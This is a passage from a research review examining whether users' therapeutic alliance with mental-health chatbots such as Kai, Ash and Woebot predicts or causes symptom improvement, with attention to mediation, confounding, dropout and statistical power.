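| 0.12 | Bond in web programs | 543 |
| 0.10 | Bond in CanRelax | 783 |

Of the four studies in the earlier table, only the Ash study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21. A study the size of CanRelax has about a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.18. The Clare follow-up, with 53 people, had about a one in three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21. A study this small would therefore usually produce a nonsignificant result, even if alliance predicts outcomes as well as it does in web programs.

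Small studies can also overestimate the association. With 38 people, a correlation has to reach 0.32 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.21, any significant positive result will be at least 50% too high. If researchers report the association mainly when it is significant, published results will make alliance look more important than it is.

These numbers refer to people who remain at the end of the study. At CanRelax's retention rate of 117 out of 277, researchers would have to start with about 570 users to finish with 240. At the Clare study's rate, where 53 of 348 active users remained after four weeks, they would need nearly 1,600. Recruiting that many is realistic for a popular app, but if most of them leave, the final sample may no longer resemble the people who signed up.

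A cheaper option is to combine the original data from finished studies, as Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues did for 17 studies of face-to-face therapy. The CanRelax data are public. Combining them with data from the 202 Woebot users who completed all the alliance ratings and the 106 people assigned to Therabot would give a sample of 425, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14. The chatbots and questionnaires differ, so researchers would have to analyze each study separately before averaging the results. But they wouldn't have to recruit anyone, and the Woebot ratings from day three would help show whether alliance predicts later improvement.

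## Whether alliance works by keeping people using the chatbot

If people who trust a chatbot do slightly better later, one natural explanation is that they keep using it. For example, the woman who dreads her weekly meeting might like her chatbot enough to open it four evenings a week instead of one. She would then question her anxious thoughts more often, and the extra practice would ease her anxiety. In that case, her alliance would have helped her by increasing her engagement, meaning her recorded use of the chatbot in active days, sessions, messages or minutes.

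Statisticians call this mediation. They split the association between alliance and improvement into two parts:

total = direct path + (alliance to engagement × engagement to improvement)

The product in brackets is the indirect path. If each extra point of alliance goes with two extra sessions, and each extra session goes with half a point of improvement, the indirect path is one point of improvement per point of alliance. The direct path covers everything else, such as the relief of feeling understood, which the woman might get from a single conversation.

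### The Kai trial

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) describes a trial in Israel that tested this idea with Kai, a generative chatbot that people message through WhatsApp or iMessage. Kai mixes open conversation with exercises from CBT and related therapies, and prompts users every morning and evening. The researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or a waitlist.

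After 12 weeks, students in the Kai group had improved on the GAD-7 anxiety scale by about 2.2 points more than students in either of the other groups. Their depression had improved by 2.0 points more than the waitlist group's. Symptoms of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not differ between the groups.

Kai also used software to scan the students' messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed the flagged chats and could contact the student. According to Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*, a human support team is available around the clock. Some of the students' trust, and some of the benefit, may be due to these people rather than the software. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* notes that Shoshani, the lead researcher, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai.

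*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, July 2026) reported on 977 students who had been through the same three conditions. This is almost certainly the same trial as in the April paper, so the July paper adds new analyses but doesn't independently confirm the earlier results. Both papers give the same registration number, and the registry entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (ISRCTN, 2025), lists a total enrollment of 995, too few to include a second group of 977. Average use was also nearly identical, at 1,643 words a week in the July paper and 1,645 in the April one. The July paper doesn't cite the April paper or explain why it has 18 fewer students.

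In the July paper, average anxiety in the Kai group fell by less than a point, from 7.22 to 6.31, while on the waitlist it rose from 7.50 to 8.66. More than half of Kai's advantage came from the waitlisted students getting worse, during a period of prolonged security tensions in Israel. Kai may have done more to keep anxiety from rising than to reduce it.

### The path model

The students rated Kai on 15 items about its warmth, empathy and professionalism. This is a narrower idea of alliance than Bordin's, and it leaves out task agreement, the part that best predicted outcomes in online programs. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives the results of the mediation analysis:

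| Path | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance to engagement | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.43 |
| Engagement to symptom change | −0.58 | −0.69 to −0.46 |
| Alliance to symptom change, through engagement | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.10 |

All three numbers are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means fewer symptoms. A student whose alliance rating was one standard deviation above average tended to use Kai 0.31 standard deviations more than average. If engagement was measured by messages sent, as the researchers had planned, that is about 46 extra messages over 12 weeks. One standard deviation of extra use was associated with symptoms 0.58 standard deviations lower. An alliance rating one standard deviation above average was therefore associated, through extra use, with symptoms about 0.18 standard deviations lower (0.31 × 0.58).

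The April paper's abstract is worded as if −0.58 were the association between alliance itself and improvement, which would be about twice the size of the average correlation in human therapy. ReachMD's version is almost certainly right, because 0.31 × −0.58 rounds to −0.18, the value of the indirect path.

Neither the abstract nor ReachMD reports the direct path, so we can't tell whether engagement accounts for all or only some of the association between alliance and improvement. If the direct path were zero, the total would be 0.18, the same as the correlation among CanRelax users.

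Alliance also explains only about 10% of the differences in how much students used Kai.

### Trust first or use first

In the mediation model, alliance leads to engagement, which leads to improvement. But according to the ISRCTN entry, students rated Kai's supportive qualities only at three months, when the program ended. The researchers therefore measured alliance after students had sent all the messages it was supposed to encourage.

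A late rating could still reflect trust that students had felt since the first week. But it could equally reflect 12 weeks of use, or relief that had already come. If there is no direct path, the numbers fit all of these accounts:

- Students who trust Kai write more, and writing more helps them. The expected correlation between alliance and improvement is 0.31 × 0.58 = 0.18.
- Students who write more improve more and also grow fonder of Kai, but their fondness has no effect on anything. The expected correlation is again 0.31 × 0.58 = 0.18.
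- Students who start to feel better keep writing, and those who keep writing grow fonder of Kai. The expected correlation is 0.58 × 0.31 = 0.18.

Researchers can't use a statistical test to distinguish between these accounts if they measured each variable only once. In a mediation analysis, they assume which variables affect which, then estimate how strong each effect would be if that assumption were true.

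Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), the trial's protocol, predicts that alliance will increase engagement and that engagement will in turn improve mental health. It dates from May 2025, about a month after the trial began but before any student could have finished the program, so the researchers did not invent this explanation after seeing the results. But a correct prediction about the size of the correlations would not show which variable came first.

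### Who writes a lot

The trial randomly assigned students to Kai or a waitlist, but it didn't randomize how much they trusted Kai or how often they wrote to it. Suppose one student in the Kai group is conscientious, answers every morning prompt, rates Kai highly and would have coped fairly well on the waitlist too. Another is overwhelmed, ignores the prompts and gets worse. Comparing them makes writing to Kai look helpful even if it did nothing for either. The waitlist can't correct for this, because we can't tell which students on it would have written a lot.

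A mediation analysis therefore also assumes that nothing outside the model influences both alliance and engagement, and that nothing outside it influences both engagement and improvement. Interpreting the direct path from alliance to improvement requires the same assumption about those two variables. The first two assumptions are doubtful for Kai.

Loneliness could explain part of the association between alliance and engagement. In the July paper, the 51 loneliest students wrote an average of 2,490 words a week to Kai, compared with 1,217 for the 71 least lonely. Lonelier users of Clare rated their alliance with it higher (a correlation of 0.25). If the same was true of Kai, loneliness would make alliance and engagement rise together even if neither affected the other. Shoshani and colleagues combined loneliness, low social support and insecure attachment (a tendency to fear rejection or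 avoid closeness) into one factor, which predicted engagement with a coefficient of 0.41. Multiplying 0.41 by 0.25 gives 0.10, so a common cause of this kind could produce about a third of the 0.31 association between alliance and engagement.

Lonelier students also benefited more. Kai's advantage over the waitlist on anxiety was 2.9 points among very lonely students and 1.1 among the least lonely. In a second mediation analysis, Shoshani and colleagues found that engagement accounted for nearly all of the link between the combined factor and improvement in anxiety. The path from engagement to lower anxiety was 0.44, and the direct path from the combined factor was 0.02.

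This analysis has one advantage over the first because students reported their loneliness before they started writing to Kai. But the researchers devised it after the trial and warn readers to treat it with caution. It also doesn't include alliance. Lonely students might write more because they have few other people to talk to, even if they don't especially trust Kai.

As for the second assumption, the July paper makes a rough check possible. It reports how strongly the number of messages predicted each outcome, after adjustment for symptoms at the start and for loneliness, support and attachment. The average student sent 221 messages. If messages caused the improvement, and a student who sent none would have done as well as someone on the waitlist, the improvement predicted by 221 messages should match Kai's advantage over the waitlist:

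| Outcome | Predicted from 221 messages | Kai's advantage over the waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Depression | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| PTSD symptoms | 0.9 points | 0.2 points, not significant |
| Well-being | 5.2 points | 8.9 points |
| Life satisfaction | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |

For anxiety and depression, the two columns match well, as they would if writing to Kai helped. They don't match for PTSD, where students who wrote more had fewer symptoms at the end even though Kai had no measurable effect. A simpler explanation than Kai helping heavy writers and harming light ones is that people who write a lot tend to improve more anyway. If so, that tendency probably also explains some of the association for anxiety and depression. Life satisfaction shows the opposite mismatch, since Kai clearly improved it but the number of messages hardly mattered.

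The group-therapy results are a further reason to doubt that trust and time explain Kai's results. Group therapy did no better than the waitlist on anxiety, although students spent about as much time in it as others spent with Kai. They attended an average of 10.3 of their 12 90-minute sessions, or about 77 minutes a week, while the July paper estimates that students spent 82 minutes a week with Kai. (The estimate seems to assume a fixed rate of 20 words a minute, so it adds no information beyond the word counts.) *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) also reports that students rated Kai about as warm and professional as the group therapists.

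The two treatments had quite different effects on anxiety, despite similar ratings and similar hours. An hour shared with about 20 other people differs from an hour of private messages, and Shoshani and colleagues suggest that it mattered that Kai was available when people felt anxious. That is plausible, and if so, the timing of use may matter more than the amount.

### Days, minutes and messages

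Engagement predicted improvement much less well among users of Ash. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* followed 1,284 people who started using Ash in the first half of 2026 and answered questions in the app at the start and after four weeks. They rated their life satisfaction, relationships and sleep, and reported how many days in the past week they had left home. All four improved a little on average.

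People who used Ash on more days improved slightly more. Active days explained 0.6% to 1.2% of the variation in week-four scores that remained after accounting for starting scores, equivalent to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.11. Someone who opened Ash on 27 of the 28 days would on average end up about half a point higher on the 11-point life satisfaction scale than someone who opened it on 7. Results were similar for sessions and minutes, but the number of messages did not significantly predict any of the four outcomes.

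That does not fit well with the Kai trial, where the number of messages was one of the best predictors of improvement. The two studies measured different outcomes, since the Ash study did not measure anxiety or depression. Its participants had also all stayed long enough to answer the second questionnaire and used the app more than a random sample of Ash users did. With most light users missing, any effect of use would be harder to detect. Still, the sample was nearly four times the size of the Kai group, so an association close to as strong as Kai's should have been detectable.

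The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether Ash caused any of the improvement. Ash's maker employs two of the four researchers and has paid or funded the other two. They still reported the null result for messages, which does little to promote Ash.

The Ash results also bear on whether trust or use comes first. Users answered the study's single alliance item, about shared goals, after their first session and again at week four. When the analysis adjusted for the first rating, all four measures of use, including messages, predicted the second. Use came before the change in alliance, which is the reverse of the order in the Kai model. The associations were again small, explaining about 2% of the remaining variance.

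The same data could test the other direction, whether early trust keeps people coming back. If it does, users who rated Ash highly after the first session should have had more active days over the next four weeks. The researchers have both measures but did not report whether the ratings predicted later use.

### Low use with a strong alliance

In the 2022 Woebot study, the people with the strongest alliance used the app least. If alliance worked mainly by keeping people in the app, they should have been among the heaviest users. *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention* calls these 63 people "efficient engagers." Their depression scores fell by an average of 5.3 points over eight weeks, compared with 2.4 points among the 81 "typical utilizers" and 4.0 among the 58 "early utilizers," who used Woebot most in the first week.

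The efficient engagers also started with the highest depression scores, which gave them more room to improve, but that doesn't seem to fully explain their results. Their average score fell by about half (from 10.3), while the typical utilizers' fell by a little over a quarter (from 8.7). A bigger problem is that the differences in use between the groups could be due to chance. The study also had no control group, and the efficient engagers already considered themselves more resilient at the start. The study is good evidence that low use can go together with a strong alliance and good results, but not that using Woebot less is better.

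What these users did outside the app may explain the pattern. About 71% of them said they had applied Woebot's suggestions in daily life to a large or very large extent, compared with 44% of the typical utilizers. For example, a person could learn in one short session to write down the evidence for and against a worry, then do it on paper before every meeting for two months, and the app would record only the one session. The importance of task agreement in online programs is a reason to expect that alliance helps by persuading people to try what the chatbot suggests. If it does, researchers who count messages will miss much of its effect.

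Alliance isn't related to every kind of use, either. In the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, 266 members of the general public reported how often they talked to chatbots such as ChatGPT about their mental health and how long a typical conversation lasted. Alliance had a correlation of 0.26 with frequency and 0.03 with duration. Among 73 students, the correlations were 0.36 with frequency and 0.33 with duration, but these are based on few regular users, since more than two thirds of the students rarely had such conversations and none had them daily. Participants answered all the questions at once, so the survey can't show whether trusting a chatbot leads people to use it more often or using it more often leads them to trust it. It also did not measure symptoms. Among the Clare users who stayed for four weeks, those who sent more messages rated the alliance lower.

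### When more use is a good sign

Heavy use can mean that a chatbot is helping, that a person is in distress, or that opening the app has become a habit. Researchers can't tell which from the total number of messages, but they sometimes can by comparing when people use the chatbot with when their symptoms change.

More use is a good sign if improvement follows it. The woman with the weekly meeting might write to her chatbot every evening for two weeks, feel less dread in the third, and then write less because she no longer needs to. She would count as a moderate user who improved a lot. Someone who wrote as often for two weeks and then quit in frustration could have the same total use. By week 12, 39% of the students with Kai were no longer active, probably including both people who had improved and people who had given up.

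Use that rises after a bad week is more likely a sign of need. The loneliest students' long messages to Kai may have helped them, but they also show how much those students wanted someone to talk to. Shoshani told HCPLive that Kai can check in with users during difficult periods, so a struggling student may send more messages partly because Kai has contacted her more. This pattern would tend to hide a benefit of use, because the people who write most would include many who are doing badly.

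Habit is the more likely explanation when use stays high whether symptoms rise or fall. A fifth of the Ash users opened the app on at least 27 of the first 28 days. Some may have been practicing something useful every day, while others may have opened it out of habit. Daily use can also turn into dependence, which would look like excellent engagement in a count of active days.

To separate these cases, researchers would need to compare each person's use and symptoms week by week, as Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues did with alliance and symptoms in face-to-face therapy. They could then see whether a student who writes more than usual in one week has less anxiety than usual in the next, and whether a rise in alliance comes before a rise in use. The Kai team may already have much of the data, because Kai logged every message and the trial's protocol called for weekly monitoring of distress.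 Only weekly alliance ratings would be missing, because students rated alliance just once.

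## Whether a stronger alliance causes improvement

CanRelax users with a stronger alliance had slightly less distress six weeks later, but that could be true even if alliance did nothing to reduce distress. People may rate a chatbot highly because they already feel better. High hopes or a habit of giving favorable answers could raise both the rating and the reported improvement. The correlation also depends on who stays in the study until the end.

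### Other explanations for the correlation

Early improvement is the most serious alternative explanation, because in face-to-face therapy, patients who arrived feeling better than usual rated the alliance higher that day. To rule it out in a chatbot study, researchers need a symptom score from just before the alliance rating. They could then compare users who had improved equally up to that point and see whether those with a stronger alliance improved more afterward. None of the four chatbot analyses compared earlier in this report did this. The Swedish trial of two AI therapists collected suitable weekly scores, but from only 68 users.

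In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, average alliance among the 1,284 Ash users rose from 3.38 to 3.64 on a five-point scale over four weeks. This increase of 0.20 standard deviations was about as large as the improvements in their sleep, relationships and life satisfaction. Because alliance and well-being were measured only twice, at the start and end of the same four weeks, the averages can't show which changed first.

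To check whether expectations explain the correlation, researchers have to ask about them before people first open the chatbot. Schläpfer and colleagues did this, and the correlation remained after they adjusted for the answers. But a good first session can raise someone's hopes, and researchers can't measure that change by asking beforehand. A stronger test is to randomly assign people to different expectations, as a trial in Stockholm tried to do.

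Some people answer almost any question favorably, so they tend to report both a strong alliance and little distress. Adjusting for starting symptoms removes part of this problem, since these people probably reported little distress at the start too. It doesn't help with people whose answers become more favorable during the study, perhaps because they have grown fond of the chatbot and want it to do well. To address this, researchers need an outcome that users don't rate themselves, such as an interview with a clinician who hasn't seen the alliance scores. All four chatbot analyses relied on questionnaires.

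An easier check is to include a question that the chatbot shouldn't affect. The Ash study included something close to this, a measure of grandiose self-perception, which did not change over the four weeks. So users were probably not just describing themselves more positively over time. A more informative test would be whether people who rate a chatbot highly also give more positive answers to unrelated questions.

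Dropout could bias the correlation in either direction. If the people who leave dislike the chatbot and aren't improving, as Schläpfer and colleagues suspect of CanRelax users, the correlation among those who stay will usually be weaker than among everyone who started. But some people may leave because they have recovered and find the chatbot tiresome, while others may like it but leave to look for more effective help. If enough people in both groups leave, alliance and improvement will be correlated among those who stay, even if they were unrelated among everyone who started.

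To rule this out, a study has to get early alliance ratings from nearly everyone and later symptom scores even from people who have stopped using the chatbot. The Therabot trial kept nearly everyone, so it could provide a good test. Other trials lose many more people, and not at random. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) found that people with a more favorable attitude toward AI were more likely to complete the final survey. The odds of completing it were about 1.5 times as high for each step up on the attitude scale.

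### Making a chatbot warmer

Statistical adjustment can't account for all of these explanations at once. A better approach is to randomly assign people to a warmer or plainer version of a program.

The classic example is *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions* (Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, 2005), which tested an animated exercise coach named Laura. People talked to Laura at home for about ten minutes a day for 30 days, mostly by picking replies from menus. There were two versions of Laura. Both set goals, praised progress and suggested ways around obstacles. The relational version also made small talk, expressed sympathy when users felt unwell, called them by their first names and joked with them.

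The extra warmth strengthened the bond but didn't significantly raise total alliance scores. On day 27, the 33 people with the relational coach rated the bond at 4.64 out of 7 on average, and the 27 with the plain coach rated it at 4.33. Task and goal agreement hardly differed between the groups. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that relational behavior significantly increased the working alliance. When people said goodbye to Laura on the last day, 69% of the relational group chose a farewell saying they would miss her, compared with 35% of the other group.

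The stronger bond did not lead to more exercise. In the last nine days, both groups were active for at least 30 minutes on about 6.2 days a week. People with the relational coach averaged 9,523 steps a day and people with the plain coach averaged 10,435, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial was too small to detect a realistic effect of bond on behavior, so this result doesn't rule one out. The relational coach raised the bond by about 0.32 standard deviations. Suppose each standard deviation of bond adds 0.2 standard deviations of walking, which is generous given how weakly bond predicts outcomes in web programs. The relational group should then have walked 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064 standard deviations more, or about 220 steps a day. A trial with 60 people can reliably detect only differences of about 2,400 steps or more. Detecting a difference of 220 steps would have required nearly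 4,000 people per group.

In every experiment of this kind, if a new feature improves the alliance a little, and alliance improves outcomes a little, the feature's effect on outcomes through alliance is the product of two small effects, so it can be hard to detect.

Some features don't even improve the alliance. *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change* (Cohen Rodrigues, de Buisonjé et al., 2024) tested a scripted chatbot that encouraged 121 young adults to walk more for three weeks. The researchers separately varied two sets of features, one that made the chatbot look more human (a photo-like avatar, emoticons and delayed replies) and one that added empathy, humor and small talk. Neither had a clear effect on alliance. Participants with a stronger alliance did complete more of the daily sessions, and because the app recorded these automatically, a tendency to answer favorably can't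 explain the link. But as in the Kai trial, participants rated the alliance only at the end, so their use of the chatbot may have come before the alliance.

The groups' results also show how dropout can mislead:

| Version of the chatbot | People | Gave an alliance rating | Median alliance (12–60) | Median days completed (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human look only | 24 | 14 | 45 | 7 |
| Empathy and small talk only | 29 | 22 | 42 | 16 |
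| Both | 31 | 19 | 34 | 6 |
| Neither | 37 | 25 | 34 | 14 |

The chatbot that was more human only in appearance got the highest alliance rating, but its users completed half as many sessions as users of the plainest version. Only 14 of its 24 users rated the alliance, and those who had lost patience with the chatbot were probably less likely to respond. The researchers hadn't told participants whether they were talking to a person or a program, so they suspect that the human appearance raised expectations that the scripted replies couldn't meet.

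*Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* found that people guided by a physical robot reported doing more of their exercises than people guided by an avatar or by text. But the study had only about 13 people per group, so it is weak evidence on whether a better alliance was the reason.

Generative chatbots can seem more natural without seeming more caring. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three GPT-4o chatbots for eight days. One moved users through the stages of a therapy program and kept a memory of earlier conversations. Another had the same exercises but less structure, and the third had no therapy instructions. Users rated the most structured version clearly more natural, at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.04 and 3.21 for the others. Ratings of trust and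 empathy did not differ significantly, and the version without therapy instructions had the highest average for empathy. The study did not measure symptoms.

The largest experiment on empathic replies measured symptoms but not alliance. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a six-week online CBT program with 1,187 Japanese adults. In one version, software analyzed what users wrote and returned sympathetic messages and advice through an animated character. In the other, the character gave only neutral replies such as "Uh-huh." A third group was on a waitlist.

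Participation fell in both treatment groups, but less in the group that received sympathetic replies. By the sixth week, a little over 40% of that group were still doing the exercises, compared with about 30% of the group that received neutral replies. Depression did not differ between the two groups after the program. The average PHQ-9 score was 7.90 with sympathetic replies and 7.75 with neutral ones.

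So the messages probably kept some people in the program without making them less depressed. One reason may be that the program did little to help. Neither version was significantly better than the waitlist, so keeping people in the program can't be expected to help much.

The researchers credit empathy in particular, because people who received a sympathetic message in the first week had about ten times the odds of continuing. But users had to do an exercise to get a message, so this may mostly mean that people who started the exercises in the first week were more likely to continue.

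Changing how an AI behaves can make people feel better understood by it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a language model to make it more or less relationship-seeking. In their main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Participants who talked with relationship-seeking versions scored about 10 points higher on a 100-point measure of feeling connected and understood than those who talked with relationship-avoiding ones. But the relationship-seeking group did not find the AI more helpful, and four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

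That result is a reason not to assume that feeling understood makes people healthier. It is weaker evidence about therapy, because the participants came from the general public. Many had little to recover from, and some talked with the AI only about politics. None of these experiments measured both alliance on a standard scale and symptoms of depression or anxiety.

### Changing the partner

Other trials compare entirely different partners. The trial in *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* has both alliance and symptom scores. Its researchers randomly assigned 148 Chinese students to a week with XiaoE, a chatbot that teaches CBT, with a general-purpose chatbot called Xiaoai, or with an e-book about depression. Students rated the alliance at the end of the week on a 12-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 60:

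| Partner | Alliance | Bond (maximum 20) | Change in PHQ-9 after 1 week | Change after 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoE | 53.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| E-book | 50.4 | 17.1 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Xiaoai | 50.7 | 17.3 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

Students who used XiaoE had the strongest alliance and the largest fall in depression, but this doesn't show that the alliance caused the improvement. XiaoE also taught a CBT skill every day, responded to what students wrote and sent reminders. Each of these could have reduced depression even if students had felt nothing for the chatbot. Feeling better may also have led students to rate the chatbot more highly.

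The other two groups make it doubtful that alliance explains the results. Students gave the e-book and Xiaoai almost equal alliance scores, yet after a week depression had fallen by about 1.5 points more in the e-book group, a statistically significant difference. Depression fell only about 1.0 point more with XiaoE than with the e-book, although XiaoE's alliance score was 3.6 points higher. So the larger difference in depression was between the two groups with nearly equal alliance scores. By one month, most of the gap between the e-book and Xiaoai had closed.

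The e-book's score is also an example of favorable answering. Students gave it 17.1 out of 20 for bond, although about half said they had read it only once. A book can't like or respect anyone, so much of that score must come from how people answer such questions. The e-book got 84% of the maximum score for alliance, so a high score for a chatbot is weaker evidence of an alliance than it seems. The researchers also report alliance scores for all 148 students, though 23 had dropped out by the end of the week, so some of the scores may be estimates.

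Kuta and colleagues compared two generative chatbots. For three weeks, 44 adults used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps toward what they want. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the questionnaire-only group.

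The two chatbots might still differ, since the results are compatible with ChatMind being better by about 2.6 points or worse by 2.2. The trial didn't measure alliance. If it had, and people had felt much closer to one of the chatbots, the similar outcomes would have been evidence that closeness matters little.

*AI or human?* (2026), a Stockholm University trial of online CBT for social anxiety, went further by separating who helped people from who they thought was helping them. The 263 adults all followed the same nine-week program, except for those on a waitlist. Four of the six groups got weekly written feedback on their homework, from an AI in two groups and from a human therapist in the other two. The researchers told one AI group and one therapist group the truth about who was writing, and misled the other two.

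Before the researchers assigned them to groups, about three in four participants expected better results from a human. But anxiety fell from about 40 points to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with human feedback. Some people with AI feedback wrote back that no one had ever understood them so well. Neither the actual nor the stated source of the feedback measurably affected anxiety or how strong participants felt the relationship was.

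This evidence that expectations don't drive improvement is weaker than it first appears, because many participants didn't believe what they were told. When the researchers asked them afterward who had written the feedback, most leaned toward AI, including many who had had a human therapist. Only those who had a human therapist and had been told so tended to guess human, and even they were unsure.

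The trial also can't show what a stronger alliance would do, because alliance was about the same in every group. It tested AI-written feedback that a psychologist checked before sending, rather than a chatbot working alone. The trial was also smaller than planned, so it could have missed moderate differences between AI and human feedback. The target was 480 people, according to ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), which is almost certainly the registry entry for the same trial.

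The trial's most useful data on alliance may be still to come. The registry entry lists weekly ratings of both alliance and social anxiety. With about 175 people receiving feedback, the trial could provide up to 1,400 alliance ratings, each paired with the next week's anxiety score. That is about five times as many pairs as in the trial of two AI therapists. Researchers could use them to check whether people are less anxious the week after they rate the alliance higher than usual, and whether this differs between AI and human feedback.

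### An experiment that could isolate alliance

To test whether alliance itself helps, researchers would need to compare versions of one chatbot that have the same exercises, reminders and availability and differ only in features meant to improve the alliance. They would have to confirm that alliance differed between the groups within a week or two, before symptoms differed. They would also need to track symptoms in everyone, including people who quit.

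The experiments so far have mostly varied how warm, human or natural a program seems. These features target bond, which in web programs predicts outcomes less well than task agreement does. A more promising experiment would try to improve task agreement. One version of a chatbot could ask the woman who dreads her weekly meeting to list the evidence for and against her worry. The other could first ask what she thinks goes wrong in these meetings, then explain how the exercise might help with that.

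If the second version raised alliance by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of alliance reduced symptoms by 0.2 standard deviations, the groups' symptoms would differ by 0.1 standard deviations. That is about 0.6 points on the PHQ-9, and detecting it would take nearly 1,600 people per group. Researchers can't reduce that number by making the chatbot as warm as possible, because Kirk and colleagues found that people became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking versions.

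With enough participants, researchers could estimate the effect of alliance by dividing the difference in symptoms by the difference in alliance. If the better version raised alliance by 0.35 points and lowered PHQ-9 scores by 0.6 points more, each additional point of alliance would appear to lower PHQ-9 scores by about 1.7 points.

That calculation assumes that the new feature helps only by improving the alliance, which may be wrong even in a carefully designed experiment. The woman might improve because she now understands the exercise's purpose and does it better, whatever she thinks of the chatbot.

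Testing several features that improve the alliance in different ways would help with this problem. One version of a chatbot could explain its exercises better, another could remember more of earlier conversations, and a third could be warmer. If each version reduced symptoms by about the same amount for each point it added to alliance scores, the alliance would be the most likely reason. If the warmer version raised alliance scores as much as the others but left symptoms unchanged, the other versions probably helped for another reason, such as better use of the exercises.

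## When people feel connected but do not get better

Even if a strong alliance helps a little, many people will feel close to a chatbot and benefit little from it. With a correlation of 0.2 between alliance and improvement, about 44 of every 100 people with an above-average alliance still improve less than average. Most of these mismatches are probably ordinary variation. More worryingly, for some people the connection may hold back improvement by taking the place of something that would help more.

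People may rate their connection with a chatbot highly but be no better off than they would have been without it. Symptom scores alone can't show whether this has happened, because they can fall without any help from the chatbot. A steady score can also be a benefit if it would otherwise have risen, as anxiety scores did in the waitlist group of the Kai trial. Researchers can therefore usually identify this lack of benefit only at the group level, by comparing chatbot users with a control group.

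Divergence can take three forms:

| | Right after a conversation | Weeks later, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection without benefit | Little or no relief | No difference |
| Short-lived comfort | Less distress | No difference |
| Connection with harm | Often less distress | More distress, dependence on the chatbot, or less contact with people |

Researchers who ask about symptoms once a month can't tell whether people who felt connected to a chatbot got no benefit or felt better only briefly. They also won't notice that someone has become dependent on the chatbot or withdrawn from other people unless they ask about that specifically.

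### Alliance, attachment, companionship and reliance

Suppose the woman who dreads her weekly meeting has used her chatbot for six months. She does its exercises, thinks they suit her problem and feels respected, so her alliance is strong. She turns to the chatbot before anyone else when something frightens her, and she felt lost when the app was down for a day. Psychologists would call this attachment, the tie to whoever a person seeks out for safety. She also chats with it about television on quiet evenings because she likes the company, which is companionship. She no longer emails her manager until the chatbot has approved the wording, which is reliance.

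She could score high on all four, but they have different implications. If the exercises are working, her reliance on the chatbot should fall over time, even if her alliance stays strong. The bond items on the WAI-SR would probably pick up some of her attachment and her pleasure in the company, but none of the twelve items would show that she has stopped trusting her own emails.

Much of the evidence on harm comes from studies of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for company or role-play. These studies mostly measure companionship or dependence rather than alliance, so their results may not apply to a mental health chatbot like Woebot.

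### High ratings without a clear benefit

In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people felt closer to the relationship-seeking AIs but had no discernible gain in psychosocial health. This is the clearest case of connection without benefit, although the participants were not seeking treatment.

A trial with new mothers comes closer to therapy. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) compared 144 women who used a version of Woebot for eight weeks with 123 on a waitlist. The Woebot users' median satisfaction score was 26 out of 32, and the researchers count 25 as high. Among the 97 women in the trial who had at least mild depression at the start, scores on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts) fell by 0.7 points with Woebot and didn't change on the waitlist, but the difference was not significant.

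The trial was too small to establish that Woebot users were satisfied without benefiting, though it looks that way. The sponsor ended enrollment early, and with 97 women the researchers had only about a one in three chance of detecting the modest effect they had planned for (0.3 standard deviations). Adjusted for age, race and psychiatric history, the results are compatible with anything from a benefit of 2.7 points to a harm of 0.7. Stress also fell significantly more with Woebot, by 1.6 points on a 40-point scale.

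Satisfaction also differs from alliance. The women filled in the WAI-SR too, but the researchers planned only to summarize the scores, not to test whether women with a stronger alliance improved more. Like the 2022 Woebot study, the trial missed an opportunity to test this.

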